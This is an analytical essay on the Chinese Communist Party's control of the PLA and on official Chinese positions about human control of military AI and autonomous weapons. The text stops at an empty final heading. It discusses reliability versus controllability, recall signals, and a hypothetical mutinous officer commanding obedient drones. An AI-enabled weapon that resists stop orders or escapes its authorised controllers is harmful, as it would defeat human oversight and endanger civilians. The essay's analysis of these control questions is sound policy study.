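# How authoritarian militaries think about controlling AI-enabled forces

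## How the Chinese Communist Party keeps its army obedient

Authoritarian governments rely on their armed forces to defend the country and to keep the government in power. Several now want artificial intelligence (AI) to do some of the military's work, such as sorting intelligence, proposing plans, steering drones and picking out targets. China is the main case here. Its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Chinese Communist Party and not to the state alone, and the Party has spent almost a century building institutions that make officers obey it. Those institutions control people by educating, promoting, watching and punishing them. Chinese officers and engineers now write about how to extend the same control to machines that act on their own, and Russia, Iran and North Korea face similar problems. Most of the Chinese writers take the Party's institutions for granted,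 so their debate is hard to follow without knowing how those institutions work.

### Why rulers fear their own armies

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem political scientists call the *guardianship dilemma*. Rulers respond with *coup-proofing*, measures that make it hard for their own forces to turn against them. The Dish's *Coup-Proofing* (2011) summarises an influential list of these measures that RAND analyst James Quinlivan drew up in 1999. The ruler surrounds himself with people tied to him by family, ethnicity or religion. He sets up a second army to guard the regime, as Iran did with its Revolutionary Guard Corps, and runs several security services that keep one another in check. Even with these measures in place, the regular army expects money.

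Much of this weakens the army in combat. A ruler who picks generals for their family ties passes over better ones, and forces he has deliberately set against each other cooperate badly. Paine, in *Crafting the Dictator's Military*, describes a choice between a personally loyal army and a professional army that is better at putting down threats from outside the regime.

The severity of the dilemma depends on what officers expect to happen after they betray the ruler. In the formal model in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015), plotters must overthrow the government and then defeat the enemy it was facing. A stronger enemy makes the second fight harder, so a grave external threat can make an army more loyal. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) describes another kind of betrayal, in which the army declines to fight a popular uprising or a rebellion. A competent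 army has good reason to stand aside, because it often survives the change of regime intact. In Paine's account, it defends the ruler only against a radical movement that threatens everyone at the top, including officers.

Paine's argument fits Chinese practice fairly well. A professional army that served whichever government held office could outlive the Communist Party, while officers who owe their rank to the Party have much more to lose if it falls. This helps explain why the Party reacts so strongly to proposals to "nationalize" the army. Mulvenon recounts in *Hotel Gutian* that military newspapers attacked such proposals again after Xi Jinping gathered more than 420 senior officers and officials for a conference on political work in 2014. The army has also had to choose sides before. Asia Society's *Military* (2024) notes its decisive part in arresting the "Gang of Four", the radical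 faction that lost the struggle for power in 1976, and in crushing the Tiananmen protests of 1989.

### Where "the Party commands the gun" comes from

The Red Army, from which the PLA descends, began with an uprising in the city of Nanchang in August 1927. In December 1929 its delegates met at Gutian, in Fujian province, and passed a resolution that Mao Zedong had drafted. Most of the delegates were workers and peasants, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2021). In *On Correcting Mistaken Ideas in the Party*, Mao (1929) attacked the "purely military viewpoint", the belief that an army exists only to fight, that a good soldier is automatically sound in politics, and that the political departments should answer to the military ones. He blamed it partly on captured enemy soldiers who had joined the Red Army with a mercenary's outlook. He warned that, if left alone, it could lead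 to "control of the government by the army" and to warlordism. His remedies included more political training and a rule that the Party must discuss and decide all work before the ranks carry it out.

The slogan comes from a speech Mao gave in November 1938. Mao (1938), in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, argued that the Communists needed their own army because, since the revolution of 1911, China's warlords had clung to their armies and parties without soldiers had achieved nothing. But the Party had to command that army: "the gun must never be allowed to command the Party". Mao added that no Communist should fight for personal military power, and he named Chang Kuo-tao (Zhang Guotao in today's spelling) as an offender. Chang was a founding member of the Party who had tried to rival Mao's leadership in 1935.

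The Party was still using that story in July 2025, when *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the army's high command, included it in an article explaining new rules for political officers (Tang, 2025, *CMC Reshapes PLA Political Work System*). Mao's principle thus forbids the army to rule the Party, and also forbids a Party leader to turn part of the army into his own.

The Party officially calls its control of the armed forces "absolute leadership", a phrase it wrote into its charter in 2017. The army takes its orders from the Party, and no parliament, ministry or rival party has independent authority over it. Li (2022) contrasts this with the armies of liberal democracies, which are nominally non-partisan and owe allegiance to a constitution. China's constitution says that the armed forces "belong to the people", according to The Strategist's *How China commands its ‘people’s army’* (2023).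 In practice, the Ministry of National Defence has no authority over operations and mainly handles foreign contacts and press briefings, according to Asia Society.

### Committees, commissars and political education

The Party works inside the army through three linked structures: committees that make decisions, political officers who share command, and departments that do the daily political work. *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a US Army paper from T2COM, describes these structures at each level of the ground forces. The officers' titles below follow *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* (2026) by Lim, a major in the Singapore Army.

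| Level | Political officer | Political department | Party body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group army, brigade | Political commissar | Yes | Party committee |
| Battalion | Political director | No | Grassroots Party committee |
| Company | Political instructor | No | Party branch |
| Platoon | None | No | Party small group |

The Party committee makes every major decision in the unit by vote. The commissar serves as its secretary and the military commander as his deputy, and both men are supposed to accept the result of the vote. In larger units a standing committee of about five or six leading members handles day-to-day business, which according to Lim includes military operations, personnel and logistics as well as political work. The rules allow a commander to decide alone in an emergency, but he must report the decision to the committee afterwards.

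The political commissar is a uniformed officer with the same standing as the commander. The commander runs tactics and operations, while the commissar is responsible for political reliability, morale, discipline and welfare. The commissar reports separately to the commissar at the next higher headquarters, so the commander cannot filter the reports. Lim and T2COM differ on how much this affects a commander's career. Lim writes that the commissar assesses the commander's performance for the commander's superior, whereas T2COM finds no specific input into the evaluation, only reports on loyalty and adherence to Party policy. In a party army, a bad report on loyalty would presumably do more harm than a bad report on performance, so the difference may matter less than it seems.

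Many commissars began as junior commanders, and they can take over in battle. During a clash with Vietnamese forces at Johnson South Reef in 1988, the commissar of the frigate *Yingtan* replaced the captain and led the fight. Some scholars cited by Lim think commanders still hold more power, since they and their subordinates outnumber political officers on the committees, though Lim calls the evidence uncertain. The Party has shown little doubt that it needs the system. According to The Strategist, the army went without dual command only once, for a short time in the late 1930s, and Mao restored it when disloyalty rose.

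Political education is the oldest of these tools. Political officers teach the Party's policies and values to soldiers and officers, and deal with grievances before they escalate. Education shapes how soldiers will think about an order before it is given, while the other controls mostly work by catching or punishing disobedience.

Dual command slows a unit down, and T2COM lists delay among its main weaknesses, along with open quarrels between the two leaders and a preference for loyalty over professional skill. Lim replies that most military decisions are not urgent and that a second opinion can catch mistakes. This is a fair point about peacetime, and the emergency rule is meant to cover urgent decisions. But Lim concedes that the definition of an emergency may be too vague for a smooth switch from two leaders to one.

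### Promotion and inspection

In the PLA, a commander may recommend a subordinate for promotion, but the political officer and the Party committee must approve it. Political officers also manage the personnel files. This political vetting lets the Party favour people it trusts, but it also gives whoever controls the vetting a chance to build a personal following.

Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou, the army's two most senior generals before Xi took over, sold so many posts that, according to Asia Society, they had in effect created a private army inside the PLA. Xi responded by rotating officers more regularly and, at senior levels, pairing commanders and commissars who did not know each other well. Both are familiar methods of preventing coups in other countries. The problem persists. The high command issued new rules for political officers in July 2025 without publishing the text, and Tang reconstructed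 their likely content from 18 official articles. He concludes that improper personal ties, more than money, were the central problem, and that fair selection of officers was Xi's main concern.

Discipline inspection exists to find such networks. The army has its own discipline inspection commission, and the high command sends inspection teams to check whether units follow Party rules. Officers therefore face investigators whom neither their commander nor their commissar controls.

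### The chairman at the top

The Central Military Commission is the Party body that commands the PLA. Xi chairs it and is its only civilian. Formally, the Party and the state each have a commission, with the same members. Xi cut the membership from eleven to seven in 2017. After the purges of recent years, Reuters' *China removes two top generals* (2026) reported only two active members, Xi and one general. That general joined the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, in October 2026, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

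Under the Chairman Responsibility System, the chairman personally holds final authority over the army. The state constitution has contained this system since 1982, but the Party's charter left it out until 2017. Snape explains in *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* that the omission could have mattered in a crisis, because four to six months pass between a Party congress choosing a new chairman and the legislature confirming him in the matching state post. During those months, two men could each have claimed to be chairman.

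Citing a Chinese account of the commission's unpublished work rules, Snape reports that under the system the chairman must approve troop operations, the appointment and removal of senior officers, and the development of major weapons. He also reviews and signs every official document issued in the commission's name. Vice-chairmen "assist" him and need his permission even to leave Beijing to inspect troops. Three mechanisms support him. Lower bodies must request instructions and report back on what they did, inspectors check and press for compliance, and an information service is supposed to bring him verified facts. In 2018 the commission sent out six teams solely to inspect how well units were applying the system.

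Under Xi's predecessors, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, people spoke with some derision of a "vice-chairman responsibility system", according to Mulvenon (2022) in *CCP Decision-Making and the 20th Party Congress*. Under Xi, a Central Military Commission document of November 2017 demanded forces that are "absolutely loyal, absolutely pure, and absolutely reliable" and that let the chairman "feel assured". Writing about the revival of the chairman responsibility system in 2015, Mulvenon saw a shift from collective leadership to personal authority. This shift is hard to reconcile with Mao's warning against personal military power. Official doctrine resolves the conflict by treating the chairman as the only person who represents the Party's will to the army, so that loyalty to him is loyalty to the Party.

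Snape says outsiders may not know whether the rules work as written. A 2026 article in the China Leadership Monitor argues that even Xi has not secured absolute leadership over the army.

### One order, from Beijing to a platoon

To see how the controls work together, suppose the chairman orders an army brigade in the Eastern Theatre Command, the regional headquarters responsible for the Taiwan Strait, to move to the coast and prepare to embark.

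1. The chairman approves the operation and signs the order. Under the Chairman Responsibility System no vice-chairman may send the brigade on his own authority.
2. The order goes from the commission's joint operations command centre, which Xi heads as commander-in-chief, to the theatre command. The army's own headquarters trains and equips the brigade but stands outside this chain. Until Xi's reforms there were also four powerful general departments near the top, whose senior officers did not always respond to the centre.
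3. At the theatre command a commander and a commissar receive the order together. Party rules specify which Party bodies the theatre's own Party organisation answers to and directs during "battle tasks", so Party authority can follow the operation.
4. The order passes through the group army to the brigade. There the staff drafts a plan, the Party committee reviews it, the commissar approves it for the Party, and the commander gives final approval. Both men hold their posts because they passed political vetting.
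5. In the battalions and companies, political directors and instructors explain the purpose of the move and watch the mood. Platoons have no political officer, only a small group of Party members.
6. Reports travel back up through two chains, commander to commander and commissar to commissar. Inspectors can later examine what each man did.

If the brigade came under attack before its committee could meet, the commander could act first and account for it afterwards. At every other step, at least one person could refuse, stall or misreport, but he would risk his career, and a colleague would usually be reporting on him.

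These steps also take time, which is one reason the PLA is interested in AI. T2COM notes that the PLA is examining how AI could streamline decisions and improve command.

### The terms of the AI debate

Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into three overlapping phases. *Mechanization* brings in engines and modern weapons. *Informatization* uses information technology to improve command, guide precision strikes and make use of space and cyber capabilities. *Intelligentization* adds AI and related technologies. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) traces the current push to a 2017 speech in which Xi told the PLA to speed up the third phase. It also notes that the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for *intelligentized warfare* and that definitions remain purposefully vague. In general use, the term means war in which AI is used throughout sensing,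 command and weapons. Chinese authors expect it to give commanders a better picture of the battlefield and to shorten the time between seeing a target and acting on it.

A *decision-support system* is software that sorts information and proposes options to a commander, who is meant to make the decision. In the example above, it would help the brigade staff in the fourth step, perhaps by comparing routes to the coast or predicting where the enemy will strike. The committee, the commissar and the commander would still judge the plan, but the staff would have written it with the software's help.

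Weapons raise the question of where the human stands. Take a drone that hunts for enemy radars:

- With a human *in the loop*, the drone finds a radar and waits until a person approves the strike.
- With a human *on the loop*, it goes ahead by itself while a person watches and can step in.
- With the human *out of the loop*, nobody takes part once the drone is on its way.

These positions are less distinct in practice. An operator with two seconds to approve a strike is formally in the loop, but he may do little more than press the button.

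Writers on this subject often confuse reliability with controllability, though a system can have one without the other. A system is reliable if it does what its designers built it to do, under the conditions it will meet. It is controllable to the degree that those in authority can foresee, direct, correct and stop what it does. A drone that always hits the right radar but cannot receive a recall signal is reliable but hard to control. If it stops at once on command but keeps mistaking buses for radar trucks, it is controllable but unreliable.

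*Machine loyalty* means a system's reliable obedience to the authority that is meant to command it, and doesn't imply feeling or conviction. If a mutinous officer seized a drone unit and used it to attack the capital, the drones could fly perfectly and follow his every instruction. An engineer testing them would find nothing wrong, but for the Party they would have failed completely, because they obeyed an officer who had no authority to command them.

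## Who decides: the commander and the machine in Chinese official statements

Most official Chinese writing about military AI deals with whether a human or a machine should make the decision. That is an easier question than the one raised by the mutiny, in which the drones obeyed the wrong human. For years, the official answer has been that software may advise, but a human commander decides and answers for the result. Chinese diplomats make similar promises to other governments about weapons. Both the official writers and the diplomats refer to "the commander" or "humans" in general and seldom specify which human should have the last word.

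### How often the army repeats the promise

Jaehwan Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, measured how often this assurance appears in *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper. (Lim is a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University, not the Singapore Army major of the same surname who wrote about commissars.) The study covers more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. Lim drew a subset of roughly 57,000 that deal with AI, command or Party control.

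Lim searched the full text of every article for Chinese terms on those three subjects, then sorted the articles by theme using combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander rather than a machine. Typical phrases were "the commander decides", "humans bear final responsibility" and "human-in-the-loop". Nobody read each article to classify it, and Lim did not use an automated classifier. The counts therefore show how often the newspaper frames the issue in a certain way, as Lim acknowledges, and are no substitute for a close reading. For example, a search might match both an article explaining an American rule about human-in-the-loop weapons and one setting out a principle for the PLA.

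| *PLA Daily* articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Assert the human commander's final authority over AI-enabled operations | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | |

The assurance appeared less than once a week in 2018 and about three times a week in 2025, mostly because more was written about AI. If the share of AI articles containing it had stayed at its 2018 level, about 117 articles would have included it in 2025, so only about 36 of the 108 additional articles reflect a higher share.

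Even the change in the share is only a rough indication. The first row includes any article that mentions AI or drones, and many of those may have nothing to do with who commands. If the newspaper ran fewer items about, say, delivery drones and more about headquarters, the share would rise even if no writer had become more insistent. It would be better to compare the 153 articles with those that link AI to command, but Lim reports only that the latter "roughly tripled". If they exactly tripled, a 3.4-fold increase would raise the share by just over a tenth, and the imprecision of "roughly" could account for all of that. Writers may also have adopted stock phrases such as "human-in-the-loop" over these years, which would make the same idea easier for a keyword search to find. The numbers are good evidence that the assurance has at least kept pace with the army's enthusiasm for AI, but weak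 evidence that the army has become more insistent about it.

*PLA Daily* prints only authorised material, so a colonel who privately thinks that software plans better than his general will not publish that view there. Its articles also can't show whether brigade staffs follow the principle in exercises. They do show what position the institution has repeatedly authorised and has not revised as its interest in AI grew. Lim calls this evidence of "institutional commitment", not of sincerity. Lim applies the same standard to subjects the newspaper avoids, such as the effect of Xi's purges on the data that military AI would use. The newspaper's silence shows the limit of what the institution will say publicly, but doesn't prove that officers have missed the problem.

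### Why only a person can answer for war

The argument behind the assurance has changed little. In 2018 one contributor wrote that humans would remain the "leading factor" in war however far AI advanced. Another wrote in 2025 that AI cannot settle who should command and who should answer for the outcome, because a machine can't bear the risks of war or take the blame for them.

A longer version appeared on 31 December 2024. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, which carries a South China Morning Post report, sets out its reasons. The article says AI lacks self-awareness, works within limits set in advance by its algorithms and rarely produces anything original, while a commander can respond to events and exploit an enemy's weakness. It also says that AI's "black-box nature" leads to errors because people can't follow how the system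 reached its answer, and that AI can neither reflect on its actions nor take responsibility for them. The article adds that even autonomous missile defences, where speed matters a great deal, typically rely on human operators for the final decision, to ensure accountability.

Most of these reasons concern what AI does badly, and they lose force as the systems improve. But the point about responsibility would hold even against a machine that planned better than any general. *PLA Daily* articles tend to assert it without explaining what bearing responsibility involves. In an army it presumably means that an officer has to justify his decision to his superiors and accept punishment if it was wrong. Nobody can demote a program, put it on trial or make it ashamed. If every decision to use force needs someone who can answer for it in this way, a machine cannot make that decision.

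The army was still making this case in late 2026. *PLA Daily*'s *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026), published on 3 December, discusses how commanders' skills can meet the challenge of algorithms. It credits algorithms with fast calculation, pattern recognition and processing huge amounts of information. It assigns humans the tasks of understanding complex situations and the nature of war, making value judgements, and bearing "ultimate responsibility" (终极责任). A month earlier, *PLA Daily*'s *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026) had argued that AI makes the battlefield more transparent but does not remove uncertainty from command. It says the uncertainty moves into every link of the chain of command, where it is harder to see. This gives the commander another reason to stay involved, but it also makes his job harder because he has to judge a picture of the battlefield whose flaws the software may conceal.

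The argument from responsibility establishes that a person must answer for what a machine does, but not that he must make each decision himself, though its proponents seem to want that conclusion too. A battalion commander already answers for shots that his soldiers fire without asking him, and he could also answer for a drone that he sent to hunt radars with no further instructions. *PLA Daily* contributors leave room for this kind of delegation. According to Lim, when they discuss autonomy, they describe commanders who delegate it within set bounds and keep the authority to intervene. "The commander decides" can therefore mean that he approves every strike or only the mission.

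There is also pressure in the other direction, and it appears in the same newspaper. An article in *PLA Daily* (2021) described decisions that rest on a commander's experience alone as "dull and slow" (愚钝迟缓). The author measured the change by the OODA loop, the cycle in which a force observes, orients itself, decides and acts. By the article's figures it has shrunk drastically:

- about three days in the Gulf War of 1991
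- about three hours in Kosovo in 1999
- 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001
- 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003
- almost no delay in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, where drones found targets and struck them nearly at once

The wars differ so much that the series is more an illustration than a measurement. Still, if the last figure is a guide to future wars, a commander who insisted on approving each strike would be the slowest part of his force. *PLA Daily*'s *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), an October article on the timing and direction of military intelligentization, opens with a remark by Friedrich Engels that fits this worry. Engels wrote that once armies put a technical advance to military use, it changes how they fight almost by force, and often against the commander's will.

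### Operational words in a party army

*PLA Daily* defends the commander's role on the ground that nobody can hold a machine accountable, rather than on the ground that commanders embody the Party's authority. In Lim's corpus, operational arguments about the commander, the battlefield and the chain of command outnumber arguments about Party leadership or political control by well over 20 to 1.

One reading is that the army's stated position is sincere, and that its officers object on professional grounds to handing over decisions. Officers in other armies could share that objection. On this reading, the position constrains a leader who wants to use AI in place of officers he distrusts, because he would have to override a principle that his own army has published for years.

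The other reading is that an argument made in operational language can still serve a political purpose. Lim warns that professional responsibility and Party control are not separate spheres in the PLA. Officers who defend the commander's role also defend the standing of their profession, against algorithms and possibly against political interference. They have good reason to use neutral language. An officer who openly claimed that commanders should decide because they are the experts would come close to the "purely military viewpoint" that Mao condemned in 1929.

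The way Lim selected the articles may also have inflated the ratio. The group included only articles that gave the final decision to a commander, so they were almost certain to use operational vocabulary but did not have to mention the Party. Writers also have little reason to mention the Party each time they mention a commander, because the Party has vetted every commander in the army.

An article from August 2026, published too late for Lim's corpus, shows how the two can go together. China Military Online's *指挥员的温度与担当，始终是部队战斗力的重要源泉*, whose title praises commanders' warmth and sense of duty, reprints a *PLA Daily* story under the heading "Can AI be a good company commander?" Soldiers in a company of the 77th Group Army were joking that if AI could one day command in battle, they would no longer need their company commander. The political instructor, named only as Lin, overheard them, and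 the company's Party branch discussed the matter and organised a role-play.

An AI system played the "virtual company commander" and had to follow a preset algorithm, while Lin played the human commander. During an exhausting mountain march in the scenario, some soldiers asked for ten minutes' rest. The AI checked their physiological readings, found that they had not reached their limits, and ordered them on. A corporal called this heartless, and another soldier pointed out that it could damage morale and cause losses before any fighting began. Lin ordered a halt of a few minutes and used it to tell the men about a famous forced march by Chinese troops in the Korean War. He concluded that AI is a good tool for supporting decisions but can't replace people as decision-makers or take on their responsibility.

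The exercise is worthless as a test of AI, because the organisers gave the machine a rigid rule and a problem that the rule handled badly. It is more useful for showing how the army teaches the principle. The reasons in the story are operational (fatigue, morale and the strength of the unit), so a keyword count might well have classed the article as operational. But the Party branch set up the exercise, a political officer stood in for the commander, and the decision that beat the machine was a piece of political education.

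### Human-machine collaborative decision-making

Chinese writers favour what they call *human-machine collaborative decision-making*, in which the machine calculates, the human judges, and each makes up for the other's weaknesses. *PLA Daily* sometimes describes the software as a lower-ranking colleague. The newspaper's July 2026 report *“数智参谋”的算法升级了* is about upgrades to the algorithms of a "digital staff officer". A staff officer prepares plans and gives advice but has no authority to command.

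In *加快人工智能融入现代指挥决策,推动军事指挥决策水平提升*, an article on speeding up the use of AI in command, Zhou, Liu and Zhang justify this arrangement by arguing that decisions by unaided human brains can hardly keep up with modern war. They describe three kinds of help. In data-driven decision-making, software searches large amounts of data for connections that people have missed and passes them to the commander. In what they call autonomous decision-making, the platform combines sensing with analysis, and generates and ranks the plans itself. In the third kind, a simulation tests a plan before anyone turns it into orders.

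In the brigade that Beijing ordered to the coast, the work might go like this:

1. The software merges reports from satellites, drones and its own units into one picture of the roads, the weather and the enemy.
2. It generates many possible routes and timetables, and ranks them by speed and risk.
3. It runs the best few through a simulation in which the enemy destroys a bridge or jams the radios.
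4. The staff puts three plans before the leaders of the brigade, with the predicted result of each.
5. The commander chooses one, changes it or asks for others, after the Party committee and the commissar have done their part.
6. During the march the software compares events with the plan and proposes changes.

The commander does have the final decision here, but he may have much less influence than that suggests. If the software considered 200 routes and showed him three, it rejected 197 that he never saw, and its ranking will strongly influence him if he is tired and in a hurry. How much he really decides depends on whether he has the time and knowledge to question the list, which general statements about final authority don't show.

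The formula "humans plan and AI executes", from the December 2024 article, makes it less clear who decides. Commanders devise the strategy and tactics, and the technology carries them out under some human oversight. According to The Star, the same article also favoured a structure in which machines analyse data and suggest actions and humans make the final choice, which gives machines a good part of the planning. The two are compatible if "plan" means setting the aim and approving the method while software does the staff work. But the formula also assigns execution to AI, and in a drone attack execution includes finding the target and striking it. Although the formula sounds like a limit on AI, taken literally it would permit a good deal of autonomy in lethal strikes.

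*PLA Daily*'s *善于向“柔性指挥”要战斗力* (October 2026) recommends "flexible command", with more adaptable headquarters, groupings of units that can change quickly, and "dynamic authorisation", which presumably means widening or narrowing a subordinate's powers as the situation changes. All of this is conditional on "centralised, unified command" (集中统一指挥). Headquarters may therefore give a unit, or the software that supports it, more freedom for a time, but can withdraw it.

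### What China tells other governments

China presented a similar principle to foreign governments in December 2021, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The document, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), calls for weapon systems to be "under human control" and for efforts to ensure that humans can suspend them at any time. It makes humans the "final subject of responsibility" and asks states to set up ways to hold people accountable for AI and to train the operators. It also asks for "necessary" human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life, but does not specify how much is necessary.

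China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It lists five characteristics of unacceptable weapons. The right-hand column below gives an example of a feature that would take a weapon out of that category.

| Characteristic | Meaning in the working paper | A weapon falls outside if, for example, |
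|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough lethal payload, and the means to deliver it | it only watches or jams |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | a person takes part at one stage |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to end the operation once it has started | it accepts a recall signal |
| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | it attacks only radars |
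| Evolution | Learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond human expectations | its software stays fixed after launch |

The working paper supports a ban only on systems with all five characteristics. A drone that kills anything that moves in a valley, with nobody watching and no way to recall it, would have four of them but fall outside the ban if its software didn't learn. It also wouldn't fit the proposal's only other category, acceptable weapons, which must remain under human control, allow suspension at any time, and comply with humanitarian law, including the duty to tell soldiers from civilians. China could reply that existing law, which the working paper asks states to obey, already forbids such a drone, but then it is hard to see what the new ban would add.

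China had already published a similar list in April 2018, which Lawfare described at the time as very narrow, with many exclusions. Gerald Mako makes the fullest criticism in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). He finds that China kept the cumulative test through the 2025 expert meetings, and that the test leaves plenty of room for weapons with a human on the loop. He adds that responsibility is harder to assign with these weapons, because a human takes part without making the decision that kills someone. China reveals very little about its legal reviews of new weapons, so outsiders can't check what "human control" means in its arsenal. Mako notes that other major powers are similarly secretive.

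China's commitment on nuclear weapons is narrower and clearer. When Xi met US President Joe Biden in Peru in November 2024, the two agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions over the use of nuclear weapons. The wording covers the decision itself but does not mention AI in early-warning systems or in the analysis a leader receives before deciding, where software could greatly influence the decision without making it.

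China repeated its general position in 2025 in *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, a document it submitted to the UN under a General Assembly resolution on military AI. The document states that humans bear final responsibility and must control the relevant weapon systems. It calls this approach "people-centred" and does not mention the Communist Party.

China has been more reluctant to accept binding rules. It supports a treaty on autonomous weapons "when conditions are ripe", which means after states have agreed on definitions and scope. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution urging states to complete the elements of an agreement. According to the Lieber Institute article, 156 states voted for it, the United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*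 reports that both countries also stayed out of a declaration on responsible military AI.

Mako argues that this position lets China endorse humanitarian principles while protecting the PLA's plans for AI. That seems right, although it would also describe several other governments. The treaty's review conference of November 2026 ended in a weak compromise that left open whether any future measures would be binding, and China's five characteristics remain a proposal. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak compromise to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, emphasises Russian objections and notes that all 128 parties to the convention have to agree.

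The Chinese defence ministry used much stronger language in March 2026. A reporter asked about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and that US forces had used AI extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Ministry spokesman Jiang Bin replied that unrestricted military use of AI could lead to "technological runaway", and that the disaster in the film *The Terminator* could one day come true. He also warned against letting AI "excessively" affect decisions about war and against giving algorithms power over life and death. By saying "excessively", he accepted that AI will have some influence on decisions about war. The question gave Jiang a chance to criticise the United States, and he did not describe any Chinese safeguard.

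In the Chinese text of the statement, China's Ministry of National Defense's *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, Jiang says that humans must lead (由人主导) in military uses of AI. The ministry's English version adds that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control", and Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026) carried that version to foreign readers. The difference may come only from a translator using a standard phrase, rather than from China promising stricter control abroad than at home, since the 2025 submission to the UN makes the stronger promise in Chinese as well.

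When Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he said AI should become a trusted tool of humanity and called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency responses to keep it always under human control. The speech was about AI in general, but China Military Online carried this passage to a military audience in *视频丨习近平：确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下*, with the phrase about human control as the headline. The passage does not mention weapons, but an officer who writes that a human must have the last word over AI can now cite Xi.

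### Human control and Party control

Chinese officials use much the same language at home and abroad, saying that humans lead, bear the final responsibility and can intervene. A weapon that nobody could stop would violate both the diplomatic principle of human control and the Party's principle of control over the military. The two principles overlap in this respect. China's warnings about runaway technology may therefore be more than propaganda, since a regime so intent on controlling its armed forces has its own reasons to fear such a weapon.

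Chinese diplomats ask whether a human controls the weapon, but the Party needs that human to be someone it has authorised, acting through the channels it has laid down. The mutinous officer's drones could pass every test in China's papers even though the Party would reject him as their controller. He is human, he can suspend the drones at any time, and an investigator would know whom to hold responsible. If he attacked only soldiers, he might even comply with the rules on distinguishing targets.

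A weapon can also satisfy the Party but fall short of what the diplomats promise, because stronger political control can weaken humane control. Suppose engineers prevented mutiny by building drones that accept a stop order only from Beijing. An officer near the front sees that the drones have misidentified a hospital as a headquarters, but he has to report it and wait for Beijing to send the order. The Party's authority is intact, and a human in Beijing could in theory suspend the attack at any moment, but until his report arrives, the only person who knows about the mistake can't stop it.

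Responsibility also changes its meaning. In the diplomatic papers, it is a matter of humanitarian law and means that someone must answer for unlawful deaths. Inside the PLA, an officer is responsible to his superiors and to the Party organisation in his unit. An officer who halted an attack to spare civilians might meet the first standard but break the second if the Party committee had approved the attack and nobody had authorised him to stop it.

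China's UN documents don't mention the Party, but that doesn't prove much about who decides. Diplomats write for foreign governments, which care whether a human is in charge and have little interest in which committee appointed him. The vagueness in *PLA Daily* is more surprising, since its readers have to follow the rules. "The commander decides" was already a simplification before AI, because the army has Party committees, commissars and a chairman who approves operations himself. For nuclear weapons, the human who decides is presumably Xi. In a brigade, it could be the commander acting alone in an emergency, or a committee member voting on a plan that software wrote.

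The promise that every weapon can be suspended at any time raises the same difficulty. A system needs rules for whose stop order it accepts and for what happens if the commander wants to halt an attack and the commissar doesn't, or if both want to halt it and Beijing orders them to continue. Officers can argue over such a conflict or delay until someone senior settles it, but engineers have to set the rules before the weapon leaves the factory. Neither the position papers nor the principle that the commander decides provides those rules.

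## Why autonomous weapons strain Party control

In June 2024 Xi Jinping took the army's leaders to Yan'an, the Communists' old wartime base, for a conference on political work. He told them to keep the gun "in the hands of those who are loyal to the party", as Bloomberg (2024) translated a report by the state broadcaster CCTV. The official English account, Xinhua's *Xi stresses PLA's political loyalty at crucial meeting* (2024), omits the gun and says the armed forces must be "led by those who are reliable and loyal to the Party". Bloomberg's translation drops the word "reliable" but is closer to the Chinese slogan, which mentions both the gun barrel (枪杆子) and the people (人) whose hands hold it.

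Xi was talking about corrupt officers, and neither account mentions AI. According to Xinhua, he traced the army's political problems to a lack of ideals and beliefs, and told senior officers to search their souls and correct their faults. That advice suits an army whose weapons need soldiers to fire them, because the Party can control the weapons by controlling the soldiers.

Software that selects targets complicates Party control. Before launching a drone that hunts radars, an officer sets the area, the kind of target and a time limit. The drone's software then compares what its sensors detect with patterns from its training, and attacks when the match is close enough. The officer wanted radars in that area destroyed, but didn't choose the specific radar that the drone attacked. The engineers who chose the training images influenced that choice, as did whoever decided how close a match had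 to be, and some of these people may never have met a commissar.

PLA writers want at least some of this autonomy. A *PLA Daily* (2023) article on mixed formations of crewed and uncrewed vehicles argues that the uncrewed ones should be able to keep formation, avoid threats and carry out tasks from the crewed vehicles with relative independence. It treats relying entirely on the crews' control as a problem in complex, fast-changing combat. An earlier contributor to *PLA Daily* (2020) had warned that human supervision could weaken greatly or even disappear, from tactics up to strategic decisions. Defense One (2025) describes a strike system from Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, as a move in that direction, with autonomous capabilities that "blur the line between human oversight and machine execution".

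### Autonomy and absolute control

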